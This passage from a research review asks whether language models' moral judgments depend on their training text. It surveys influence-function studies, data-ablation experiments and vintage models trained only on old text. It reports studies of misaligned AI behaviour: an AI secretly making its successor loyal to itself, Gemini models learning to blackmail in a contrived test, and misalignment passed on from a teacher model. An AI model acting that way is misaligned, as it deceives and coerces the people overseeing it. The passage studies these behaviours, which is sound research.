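These results don't show that the models could have learned the rules without any direct examples, because all five had seen some. Patil and colleagues tested that in 2024 by removing the direct examples of each rule. Dai and colleagues report that this generally had only modest effects. Removing direct examples did more harm in Sindlinger and colleagues' larger models, whose accuracy fell to about chance on three of the four constructions. The difference may be because Sindlinger and colleagues chose constructions that were likely to depend on particular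 examples. Models seem to learn some rules from indirect evidence alone and to need direct examples for others, so we can't assume which is true of promises to the dying.

### What a moral version would need

The moral version would replace correct and incorrect sentences with pairs of cases. In one case the woman promises to publish the novel, and in the other her friend only hopes that she will. A model that has learned the rule should rate leaving the novel in a drawer as worse when she has promised to publish it. Researchers would need hundreds of such pairs about different promises, some to calculate the scores and others to test the retrained models.

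The hardest part would be filtering out the direct examples. A program can search for "themselves" after a certain kind of clause, but no grammatical pattern identifies every story in which someone betrays the dead. Another language model could do the filtering, with people checking a sample of what it keeps. Dai and colleagues didn't check their filtering by hand, so some direct examples may have remained. In a moral study, even a few missed novels could affect the result.

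The random documents used for comparison should also match the influential ones in subject. Otherwise, removing the influential documents might make the model worse at understanding stories about death, and researchers could mistake this for a change in its moral views.

The model would have to be much bigger than those in the grammar study, because a model with 67 million parameters is unlikely to give sensible moral verdicts. But with five starting models, researchers interested in one rule would need only ten retrained models instead of 270, five trained without the influential documents and five without the comparison documents.

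Even a model that learned to condemn broken deathbed promises without reading about them might only be predicting people's view, as Dawn could from her friends' old exams. The list of influential documents would help show whether it was. If the list were mostly general statements that promises are binding, the model would probably be extending a human opinion. The model might instead be responding to facts about the case if the list were mostly accounts of what dying people fear and what comforts them, although it would have learned those facts from people too.

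### The nearest attempts

Searches of the literature in December 2026 found no study that applied influence functions to a model's moral verdicts. *One Model, Many Morals* traced moral answers by matching phrases instead. *f-INE* (2025) estimated the influence of examples that taught a model a negative attitude to public figures such as Joe Biden, which is an opinion but not a judgment about right and wrong.

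*Small edits, large models* is the nearest study, and it is about animal welfare. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) looked at text that volunteers had added to Wikipedia articles about restaurants, politicians and other subjects. They trained a small model on 118 of these passages and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. In each of five training runs, the volunteers had written all ten of the passages with the most influence on questions about animal welfare. For other questions about the same organisations and people, the volunteers had written only four to six of the top ten. The influence estimates also correctly ranked the effects of leaving out five subsets of the passages, which fits Deng and colleagues' finding that short training runs are easier to analyse.

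But the random passages weren't about animal welfare, so we would expect the volunteers' passages to win whatever opinion they expressed. The study also measured how well the model predicted text, which isn't the same as what the model would say about how people should treat animals. (One of the authors belongs to the volunteers' group.)

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tried to separate opinion from subject matter. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, and the two passages in each pair differed in one feature of the writing. One might say that there is a "moral duty" to free trapped animals, and the other that there is a "protocol" for it. Influence scores for single passages didn't work. As they added pairs, the estimated effects shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the dataset. They think the two passages in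 a pair had such similar gradients that random noise in training was larger than the difference.

They then trained models on whole groups of passages and measured how well each model predicted questions about animal welfare. The apparent effect of moral wording almost disappeared when both passages in a pair used the same vocabulary, because the models had been learning words like "cruelty" rather than an opinion about cruelty.

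After earlier attempts failed, Brazilek and Dunn gave up scoring individual documents and instead trained 200 models on different text. They then gave the models 50 questions, each with two answers that used nearly the same words about animals but took different sides. Passages with explicit moral language made the models favour the pro-animal answer more than passages without it did, while hedged language had the opposite effect.

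## What changes when part of the training data is removed?

In data ablation, researchers retrain the model without certain documents and compare its verdicts with those of a model trained on all the data, rather than estimating the effect of removing them.

Ablation works best on material that is easy to recognise and to separate from everything else, and moral writing isn't like that.

### How an ablation works

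To test whether a model's view of deathbed promises depends on what people have written about them, researchers would:

1. decide exactly what to remove, such as every document that discusses whether a promise to a dying person is binding;
2. build a filter and check it on documents that people have labelled by hand;
3. fill the gap with other text, so that both models train on the same amount;
4. train one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, with the same size and settings;
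5. give both models the same moral cases in several wordings;
6. repeat the training with different random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order of the documents.

Researchers often skip the last step because it is expensive, but small differences mean little without it. Suppose the share of cases that such models condemn varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With one model of each kind, chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap only if the gap exceeds 8 points. With five of each, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6 points.

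If the verdict changes, the removed text probably contributed to the original verdict. That doesn't show that the model had copied an opinion, because the text may also have taught it facts that any careful judge would need, such as how much dying people worry about unfinished work. Or removing the text may just have made the model worse at understanding the cases.

If the model gives the same verdict after some text is removed from its training data, it didn't need that text to reach the verdict. It may still have learned the same view from the remaining documents, since similar documents can replace one another, or the filter may have missed too many of the documents it was meant to remove.

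### Removing what people write about AI

In the clearest example so far, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI.

Their keyword filter removed any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that combined a word like "robot" with a negative one like "kills". It removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including a podcast excerpt that mostly advertised a networking course. For two other models, the researchers left the data unfiltered and added AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved either badly or well.

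They then gave each model 4,174 situations with two options. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The questions came from articles and podcasts about AI safety and from a textbook. The added documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. The models chose the misaligned option (the one that served the AI's own ends) this often:

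| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus examples of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus examples of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and the unfiltered one came from an earlier project with the same setup. Their one- or two-point margins of error cover only changes in the wording and order of the questions. The drops of 14 and 18 points after filtering are probably too large to be due to chance, but the 6-point rise from the bad examples may be due to chance.

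A loss of understanding probably doesn't explain the drops. Each question had two options, so a model that didn't understand them would choose the misaligned one about half the time, and filtering moved the models away from 50%. But on a personality test, the filtered model moved towards random answers, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a poor grasp of how an AI system should behave. The same filter therefore seems to have damaged the model's understanding on one test but not the other, so researchers need to check that a filtered model understands the questions they care about.

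These results have two implications for removing moral text. Filtering left the rate of misaligned choices well above zero, so the model's choices also depended on something other than the writing about AI that the filter caught. Adding 1% of text also had a bigger effect than removing 9%. A few clear examples can outweigh a lot of ordinary text, so a filter that removed 99% of the writing about promises might still leave enough to teach a model that promises are binding.

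The effect of an ablation can also change after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training and told them that they were AI assistants. On the article questions, the unfiltered model then made the misaligned choice 41% of the time, the filtered model 31%, and the model with good examples 12%. The model with bad examples had started out worse than the unfiltered model but now did better, at 27%. The researchers have no clear explanation for this. An ablation that changes a pretrained model's verdicts may therefore have a different effect, or none, on the finished chatbot.

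### Adding text instead

Researchers can remove text to test whether a model needs it to reach a verdict. They can also add text to test whether it is enough to change a verdict, which takes much less compute because they can start with an existing model. When Tice and colleagues added their good examples only in the last 1 billion tokens before post-training, the misaligned choices fell below 1% on both sets of questions. They couldn't have run the filtering experiment this way, because by then the model had already learned from the text they wanted to remove.

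Brazilek and Dunn added passages about animals to two existing models. For each of ten features of writing, they compared training on 100 passages that had the feature with training on 100 matched passages that didn't, using five seeds. Their score is the average log probability, per token, of the answer that favours animals minus that of the other answer. Training on passages with a feature changed the score by these amounts, compared with passages without it:

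| Feature of the passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty ("conclusively confirmed") | +0.19 | +0.01 |
| Moral vocabulary ("cruelty") | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Emotion words | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| Evaluative adjectives ("admirable") | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| Story form | +0.16 | +0.03 |
| Severe harm | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Events happening now | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.06 | −0.07 |
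| Hedging ("possibly") | −0.14 | −0.10 |

The tenth feature, writing in the first person, had no significant effect on either model. All nine effects in the table are statistically significant for Llama. For Mistral, all but certainty, emotion words and evaluative adjectives are significant. An effect of 0.17 means the answer favouring animals became about 19% more probable per token, relative to the other answer.

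Before this training, both models favoured the animals on 48 of the 50 questions. Most of the training made Llama favour them less. Its score fell from 0.77 to 0.66 after passages with emotion words, and to 0.49 after passages without them. So the emotion words helped preserve a view Llama already had from pretraining, but moral vocabulary strengthened that view, raising the score to 0.89.

The largest effect on Llama came from the certainty passages, which is strange because they needn't express any moral opinion. The passages in one pair differed only in whether sensors had confirmed or merely suggested that an animal was in a ventilation shaft. The likely explanation is that the answers favouring animals were worded a little more directly than the alternatives, as Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge. Training on confident sentences could then make a model prefer those answers for their style.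 This could also explain the effect of hedging.

The result for severe harm is about the same size in both models, and in the published example neither passage takes a moral position. One describes an animal bleeding from deep cuts, and the other an animal resting calmly. If this result holds up, a model can come to favour animals more after reading about what happens to them, without reading anyone's opinion of it. Removing the opinions from its training data might then leave much of its view intact.

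### When removal changes nothing

Recent attempts to filter post-training data show how little a null result can prove. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* studied two odd behaviors in Gemini models: doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers trained a Gemini model on answers to 10,000 prompts. It picked up both behaviors when another Gemini model had written the answers, but mostly didn't when other companies' models had written them.

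Most of the doubt about the date came from 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and most of the blackmail came from 540 where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with another model's got rid of both behaviours, but deleting the same prompts and answers had almost no effect. A researcher who had tried only deletion would have wrongly concluded that these examples had little to do with the behaviours. Google DeepMind thinks that related behaviour in the remaining examples makes up for the deleted ones, though it isn't sure how.

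Other studies have also found that models can pick up a teacher model's traits from training data that doesn't openly show them. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), models learned from a badly behaved teacher model. After the researchers filtered out the 15 to 20% of training answers that were visibly bad or incoherent, the Llama model still misbehaved 39.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% without the filter. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models to favour the opinions of one group of Americans, such as Democrats. Smaller models trained on these models' answers picked up the same leaning, even though their training data had no explicit opinion questions.

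Filtering sometimes works. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) mixed 100 flattering business answers into 900 ordinary ones and removed examples it predicted would do harm. This cut the resulting misbehaviour by 26% in a 4-billion-parameter model and by 59% in a 120-billion-parameter model. But, as in Kowal and colleagues' experiment, the researchers had planted the harmful examples themselves.

### Removing post-training

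Developers often release both a base model, which has not been post-trained, and the post-trained version. Comparing the two is an ablation that requires no new training, and it tests whether the model's verdict depends on the raters and written principles used in post-training.

Yu and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. In every base model, the internal activity already distinguished violations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity from breaches of convention. The effect of post-training varied by model family. It sharpened the distinction for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral, but weakened it for all five in Qwen2.5 7B.

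Base models can also give moral verdicts, which goes beyond distinguishing disloyalty from bad manners. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had base models label moral cases by searching for a set of verdicts that fitted together well, without showing them any human labels. On two standard tests, these verdicts matched people's answers better than those that base models or chatbots gave when asked directly. A model can therefore agree with people about morality without human raters, though the agreement could still come from the human writing used in pretraining.

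Post-training has more influence on what a model says when someone asks for its opinion. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same small Llama model on two sets of example answers. In the first set, 72% of a sample of answers on contested topics were neutral, and training on it made the model 38 points more likely to be neutral about immigration. Most of that change happened in the first tenth of training. In the second set, 67% of the answers were supportive, and the model became 15 points more supportive.

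Later training on preferred and rejected answers made little difference, because both answers in the usual datasets tend to take the same position. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that took opposite positions, one training method raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points, while another hardly changed it. So if a model trained without this stage gave the same verdicts, that would show only that the ratings in that dataset didn't matter.

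Liu and colleagues found that training can also exaggerate the opinions in the data. When more than half of the example answers matched one group's views, the models' answers matched them even more often than the examples did. A second round of training on example answers split evenly between the groups removed this leaning, however strong it had been, but training on evenly split preferences left most of it in place.

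Large commercial models provide similar evidence. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and trained on example answers behaved very much like the released versions. The tests covered behavior such as refusing harmful requests and cheating on programming tasks, so the result may not hold for moral verdicts. Google DeepMind also warns against extending it to other companies' models.

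In one study, a human pattern of moral judgment seems to appear in models only after post-training. People are more likely to say that someone caused a side effect on purpose if it was harmful than if it was helpful, even when the person didn't care either way. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) asked three models to rate how intentional such effects were on a scale from 0 to 10. The base models rated helpful and harmful effects about the same, while the post-trained versions rated the harmful ones as more intentional. Replacing the activity in a single layer of the post-trained model with the base model's removed the difference.

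That may mean the models learned this human habit in post-training. But base models are poor at following instructions, and a model that gave more or less arbitrary numbers would also rate good and bad effects the same. Raimondi and colleagues would need to show that the base models can use the scale to rule this out, for example by having them rate obvious accidents and obvious murders.

### Removing promises

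Suppose a company agreed to train a model on data without any discussion of promise-keeping, to test whether the model would still tell the woman to publish her friend's novel. The filter could start by searching for words such as "promise", "vow" and "pledge". It would remove sermons about keeping one's word and a lot of philosophy.

The removal would leave novels about people who let their families down, loan agreements, news reports about broken ceasefires, and angry reviews of builders who never came back. A model trained on enough of these can learn that people rely on what others say they will do and resent those who don't do it.

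The remaining words would also convey the norm. "Betray" usually implies disapproval as well as describing an action, since people rarely use it for something they approve of. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined a small OLMo model at 37 points early in its pretraining. After 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, the model's internal activity already distinguished sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from ones like "She greeted the woman". By around step 5,000, it also distinguished cases where the moral difference depended on context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother versus lying to humiliate him.

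A stricter filter could also remove those words and stories, but it would have to be extremely accurate. Tice and colleagues designed their list to catch all 230 labelled documents about AI and other non-human minds in conflict with people. Even if those documents had been a fresh random sample, catching them all would be compatible with missing about 1.3% of such documents elsewhere. If 1% of the OLMo model's 3.2 billion documents dealt with promises, a 1.3% miss rate would leave over 400,000 of them in the training data.

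The stricter filter would also remove much of fiction, law and news. If the resulting model said that the woman could leave the manuscript in a drawer, it might have lost the norm, but it might also have failed to understand that she had committed herself to anything. Researchers could check by asking it questions that aren't about right and wrong:

- Did she say that she would publish the novel, or only that she hoped to?
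- What did her friend expect to happen after his death?
- Would he have been surprised to learn that she never sent it to a publisher?

Researchers should also test the model on moral cases that don't involve promises, and compare it with a model trained without the same amount of other text from fiction, law and news. If the model answered the factual questions correctly, judged the other cases as before, and only its judgments about promises changed, it had probably learned the norm from the removed text.

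Even these checks might not fully separate the norm from understanding. Part of knowing what a promise is may be knowing that it commits the person who makes it. Someone who took "I promise to publish it" as only a prediction wouldn't have understood the word "promise". If that is right, no model could fully understand the woman's situation without some idea that she might owe her friend something.

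Rewriting the documents may be better than removing them. Researchers could keep the stories about deathbed promises but take out the disapproval, or have half the characters treat such promises as ending at death. The model would still learn what promises are and how people use them. Google DeepMind's results also suggest that replacing text can reveal an influence that deleting it doesn't. If a model trained on the rewritten stories still condemned the woman for breaking her promise, it would at least not be repeating the majority view in those stories.

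Rewriting 1% of a corpus of 500 billion tokens would cost only roughly $2,000 to $4,000, based on Tice and colleagues' estimate that their 11 billion tokens of AI-written documents would cost $4,000 to $8,000. But a language model would have to do the rewriting, and Liu and colleagues found that a model's opinions can reach another model through text that doesn't state them. The rewriting model might therefore put its own view of promises back into the data.

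### Cost and size

Training each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost around $35,000. Training five models with a set of documents and five without it would cost about $350,000, which is a lot for a university but not for a leading AI company. Training cost is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of text. A model ten times as large, trained on thirty times as much text, would cost about $10 million, and ten of them would cost over $100 million, so researchers will probably have to run most moral ablations on small models.

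It isn't clear how well the results would carry over to models of other sizes. In Brazilek and Dunn's experiment, five effects shrank considerably in the larger model, but others stayed about the same. Brazilek and Dunn suspect that 100 passages are barely enough to change a model of that size. In *Alignment Forecasting*, by contrast, removing examples affected the larger of the two models more, though the two came from different developers.

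Small models' moral judgments are also weak. The unfiltered model in *Alignment Pretraining* chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, which is close to chance, so it may have had no settled view for the filter to remove. Leading chatbots have much clearer views, and they usually reason before answering. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning reduced how much models exaggerated the opinions in their training data but didn't stop them from learning those opinions.

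The best compromise is probably to run the same ablation at three or four model sizes and see whether the effect grows or shrinks. If removing the discussion of promises changed the verdicts of small models but mattered less as models got larger, that wouldn't show that larger models work out the answer for themselves, because they may just be better at picking up the norm from the contracts, novels and builders' reviews that the filter left behind.

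## What do models trained only on old text show?

Removing all text written after a certain year is the cleanest large ablation available, because it requires only the date of each document, whereas removing moral writing requires identifying it first. A *vintage model* is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen historical date. If no later text gets into its training data, it can't have learned its moral views from later debates, later surveys or other AI systems.

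If a model's training text ends in 1930, for example, that text contains nothing about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American civil rights movement or any Gallup poll. The model can't have memorised the poll answers, and nobody who wrote the text had talked to a chatbot. If the model still condemns the woman for leaving her friend's novel in a drawer, nothing written since 1930 is necessary for that verdict.

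The cutoff also removes later factual knowledge, including the contraceptive pill and most of modern psychology. When a vintage model and a modern one disagree about contraception, the cause could be a moral argument or a medical fact that appears in only one model's training data.

Telling a modern chatbot to answer as if it were 1930 isn't enough, because however well it imitates the period, it has still learned from what people wrote later. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program that estimates when a text was written mostly placed the results in the twenty-first century. After further training on period text, the model's passages passed this test, but experts who had to pick the one genuine passage out of four still chose it 56% of the time,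 and the retrained model's version 30% of the time. Newer models imitate the past much better. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's imitations usually come within about four years of the intended date.

### talkie and its modern twin

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, which *Introducing talkie* (2026) describes as the largest vintage model they knew of at the time. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that date because older works are out of copyright in the United States, not because it has any moral significance.

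They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. The twin does better on standard tests, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap, and the two models perform similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. This pair is therefore more useful than most comparisons between a model trained on old text and a modern one, because a difference in their moral verdicts is less likely to come from one of them misreading the question.

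The twins' training data still differs in more than date. The old documents were all scanned, and they cover a different mix of subjects from the web, which has fewer patents and more product reviews. Researchers could reduce these differences by training another twin on modern books and newspapers with typical scanning errors added. They would also want several models of each kind, as in any ablation.

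Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. Searches in December 2026 found no sign of it, and studies from September still used the 13-billion-parameter version.

The size matters because talkie is poor at writing answers. Underwood and colleagues tested models on 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, talkie gave the authentic answer a higher probability than any of the wrong ones 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its twin. Part of this gap is due to style, because a modern model assigns a higher probability to modern wording. When talkie had to write the missing text, it scored only 1.5 out of 100.

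It is better to compare the probabilities that talkie gives to "wrong" and "not wrong" than to ask for its opinion. A researcher could make this comparison for both talkie and its twin, using the woman's story with and without the promise. If the promise shifts both models towards "wrong" by similar amounts, later text has probably added little to that norm.

### How later text got in

Some material from after talkie's cutoff got into its training data, a problem called *temporal leakage*. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his legislation. It also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A vintage model is certain to be free of such contamination only if its corpus is perfectly dated. Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as free of contamination by construction,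 but they acknowledge that their own corpus was not perfectly dated.

Later text can get into the training data even when researchers are careful. A library catalogue may give the wrong year, or a publisher may have added a new introduction and footnotes to an old book. Some catalogues date a whole run of a periodical by its first issue. Modern software for reading scans is more accurate than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

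Researchers usually check a model's cutoff by measuring the probability it gives to short descriptions of later events. They convert each probability to bits (the less probable the text, the more bits) and divide by the length of the description to get a score. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports these scores for 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The paper tests its own vintage model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, along with other vintage models and a modern one. The vintage models' scores were higher for events after their cutoffs, while the modern model's scores stayed fairly flat.

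But talkie passes a similar test. Its surprise at events reported in the *New York Times* rises after 1930, even though it has learned about Roosevelt and the war. The test can show that most later text is missing from the training data, but not that all of it is.

In a large corpus, even a very small percentage of later text can be a lot. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) built a corpus of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and found the word "hitler" in 331 of its documents. He removed these and thousands of others, but estimates that later translations and other late works from one of his two sources still make up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. The rate in talkie's corpus may differ, but 0.04% of its 260 billion tokens would be about a thousand books.

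Leaked moral opinions are harder to find than leaked facts. A passage that mentions the United Nations can't be from 1925, but one arguing that a wife may take a job against her husband's wishes could be. Kocur says that later text passes his checks if it avoids modern vocabulary and recent dates, and a good deal of moral argument probably does.

Leakage mostly weakens the evidence from agreement. Leaked later text would tend to make talkie's morals more modern, so it may explain any agreement between talkie and people today, but it is unlikely to explain any disagreement.

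### Modern teachers for an old model

Levine and colleagues turned the base version of talkie into a chatbot in three steps:

1. They trained it on questions and answers made from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables.
2. They had it answer new prompts, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge how well each answer followed instructions, and trained it to prefer the better answers. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
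3. They trained it on selected conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6.

Modern values could have entered during the second and third steps. Claude Sonnet was judging whether answers followed instructions, not whether they were morally right, but it could easily have favored answers that reflected its own outlook. Post-training changed more than how well the model followed instructions, since a smaller version of talkie wrote in bulleted lists afterward. The filtering experiments also showed that one model can pick up another's opinions from text that doesn't state them.

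Even the first step of fine-tuning isn't neutral. Etiquette manuals contain a lot about keeping one's word and very little about when one may break it. A model fine-tuned on answers from them may give more conventional moral advice than the rest of its training text would support. The base model is therefore better evidence of what a model can learn from old text.

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern influence out of post-training. Each answer in TypewriterLM's training examples could use only words that appeared in a particular passage from before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". This rule excludes anachronistic vocabulary but not modern opinions. For example, a sermon on promises contains nearly all the words needed to say that promises to the dead don't matter. Modern models also helped choose which examples to keep, and Claude Opus wrote the first thousand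 questions.

### Twelve questions from old polls

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared talkie's moral verdicts with opinion polls. They took 12 questions from American surveys (eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey) on subjects including contraception, capital punishment, spanking, euthanasia, interracial marriage and women in high office. They rewrote each question as a sentence that stopped just before the verdict. One was about a wife who takes paid work although her husband earns enough for both. The model completed each sentence with a one-word judgment and then gave a reason. They ran each sentence 25 times and generally took the more common side as the model's position.

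For the eight Gallup questions, they compared talkie's position with the majority in the oldest available poll. The two matched on five.

A coin would match on at least five of the eight questions 36% of the time (93 of 256 equally likely outcomes). Yakura and colleagues suggest setting abortion aside, because the 1962 poll asked about a specific case and their sentence was general. That leaves five matches out of seven, which a coin would equal or beat 23% of the time. With eight questions, the data are compatible with a true matching rate from about 24% to 91%. It would take about 120 questions to show that a model with a true rate of five in eight does better than a coin, and only 41 passed the researchers' screening.

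The polls also date from 1936 to 1969, after the cutoff. A mismatch could mean that talkie misrepresents the opinion of its time, or that opinion changed during the Depression, the war and the decades that followed. Yakura and colleagues accept this and treat the comparison as a check on whether talkie sounds like its period, not as a test of whether it matches what people thought in 1930.

They also found that talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the 12 questions. This probably overstates the effect of removing nearly a century of text, since they had looked for contested questions and chose the four from the General Social Survey partly because public opinion on them had changed a lot. A study of ordinary questions about lying, theft and promises would probably find much more agreement. They also made GPT-5.5 choose a side, because it had declined to in nearly a third of the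 first 300 attempts.

It isn't clear which version of talkie gave these verdicts. In one appendix, Yakura and colleagues describe the model as having no instruction tuning, but in another they refer to an instruction-tuned system. If the instruction-tuned version gave the verdicts, some of them may reflect what it learned from Claude.

The study mainly measured how talking to a model affected people's views of the past. Its 240 participants talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5, and those who talked to talkie came away with a lower opinion of the morals of people a century ago. Because this result is about the participants' views, it has little bearing on whether a model's judgments are independent.

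### What a valid comparison needs

Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for experiments with vintage models. They wrote them for studies in which people talk to the model, but each also applies to a test of independence:

1. Historical grounding: researchers should say what text the model learned from, where it came from and what the model can represent. Otherwise readers may take its verdicts for the opinions of everyone alive at the time.
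2. Temporal integrity: the cutoff has to hold for the whole system that people use, including its post-training, its instructions and any safety filters, and not only for the base model.
3. Interaction specification: researchers should fix and report the wording, and explain how they chose among the model's answers, because these choices can create the difference that the study then reports. For example, talkie took "to end a pregnancy" to mean giving birth until Yakura and colleagues added "deliberately".
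4. Comparative attribution: researchers should say what the two models have in common besides the cutoff and measure what they don't, such as size, style and willingness to answer.

Their study only partly meets the fourth requirement. GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size, style, training and readiness to take a side, so they attribute their results to the combined differences and not to the cutoff alone. They point out that the modern twin would be a closer match. Comparing the base versions of talkie and its twin would also come closest to meeting the second requirement, because neither has been through post-training, but the leaked text would remain a problem.

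### Whose opinions survive in old text?

Even a model with a perfect cutoff would not represent the people of 1930. Many of them never published anything, and those who did were more likely to be educated, well connected and male. A domestic servant's opinion of her employer's promises, for example, was unlikely to be published. Libraries then chose what to keep, and later what to scan. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from books in Harvard's library, and 79% of Kocur's comes from a single Polish digital library.

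Scanning errors affect some kinds of writing more than others. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on uncorrected scans learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages by hand and gave up on nine because the software had run columns together or lost parts of sentences. Newspapers, with their narrow columns, are probably affected most. Historians would look there for readers' letters and reports of ordinary quarrels, so poor scanning may tilt a model further towards people who wrote books.

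The Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor reports in *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) that Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious methodological and historical distortions in talkie. In the headline, the magazine calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist. Kocur warns that his models reproduce antisemitic statements. We would expect a model that reflects its sources to reproduce their prejudice, but its output doesn't measure how common that prejudice was, because people who wrote about other races may have held stronger views than people who didn't.

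It is also unclear whether a model of people's writing is a model of their minds, as Underwood and colleagues note in *Chronologic*. People often publish what they think they ought to believe. The spread of a model's answers also doesn't measure the spread of opinion in a population. When asked repeatedly about euthanasia and spanking, talkie took both sides, but this doesn't show what share of people in 1930 held each view.

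These gaps matter less for testing independence than for studying history. A researcher can test whether a model needs later text to reach a verdict even if talkie doesn't represent the views of any group. But if it doesn't, she can't describe its agreement with modern people as agreement between people in 1930 and people today.

### Models with little text in common

All the moral comparisons so far involve models that learned mainly from the same kind of text. Vintage models from separate literary traditions could have much less in common. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a 983-million-parameter model on 12,262 books in classical Chinese that he selected as pre-1840 works.

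Most of these books had no publication date, so Liu first dated each one by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. With this method, the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, was read as the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus effectively ended in 1644 but also contained twentieth-century writing. Liu then used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to classify the books from their titles, categories and opening text. Claude supplied only labels, so none of its writing entered the corpus. Liu still found later prefaces, four books that may be from after 1840, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic. The trained model's coverage of events also declines from about 1820, because the court records in the corpus stop then.

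Chinese authors had their own reasons to think about promises to the dead. Sima Qian's history, written around 100 BC, tells how Prince Ji Zha silently decided to give his sword to the lord of Xu after completing a mission. The lord had died by the time he returned, so Ji Zha hung the sword on a tree by the grave, saying he had already promised it in his heart. As with the woman's promise, nobody else knew about it.

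Suppose Lüshi-1840 and the base version of talkie both gave "wrong" a higher probability when someone broke a promise to the dying. They would have learned this from authors who mostly hadn't read one another. That would be evidence against one shared-source explanation for their agreement, that the norm comes from a single religious or literary tradition.

If two models trained on old texts from different traditions agreed on a value judgment, the agreement could come from an inherited human disposition or from a good reason that authors in both traditions had noticed. The models would also add little evidence of their own, since each model's answers would reflect what a human tradition tends to approve of. Their main advantage over a library is that a researcher can ask both about a case that neither tradition discussed.

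The traditions aren't completely separate either. Liu's corpus includes translated scripture, and Victorian missionaries translated Chinese classics into English, so talkie has probably learned from some of the works in Liu's corpus. Removing those translations from talkie's training data would be a manageable ablation, because library catalogues usually label translations.

Adding Kocur's Polish model, which learned mostly from periodicals and has 349 million parameters in its largest version, would help less because Polish and English authors shared the Bible, the Latin classics and many novels. If the errors of the Polish and English models correlated at 0.6, and those of the Chinese model correlated at 0.1 with each of the others, the three models would be equivalent to about two independent ones by the formula for the effective number of judges.

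Nobody could run this test well today. Liu and Kocur built their models to study language and history, and both are probably too small to give sensible moral verdicts. Lüshi-1840 answered 34% of questions correctly on a test of classical Chinese where guessing would give 25%, although the questions were in modern Chinese. Scholars would also have to write the moral cases in each language without a chatbot's help.

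### Common descent

If the woman and talkie both condemn breaking the promise, neither got that judgment from the other, but both may have got it from the same source, because talkie learned from the sermons and novels that her great-grandparents read, and they taught their children, who taught theirs. Similarly, two students in Barnett's exam hall could sit the exam in different years, never meet, and give the same wrong answer because both had revised from Beth's notes.

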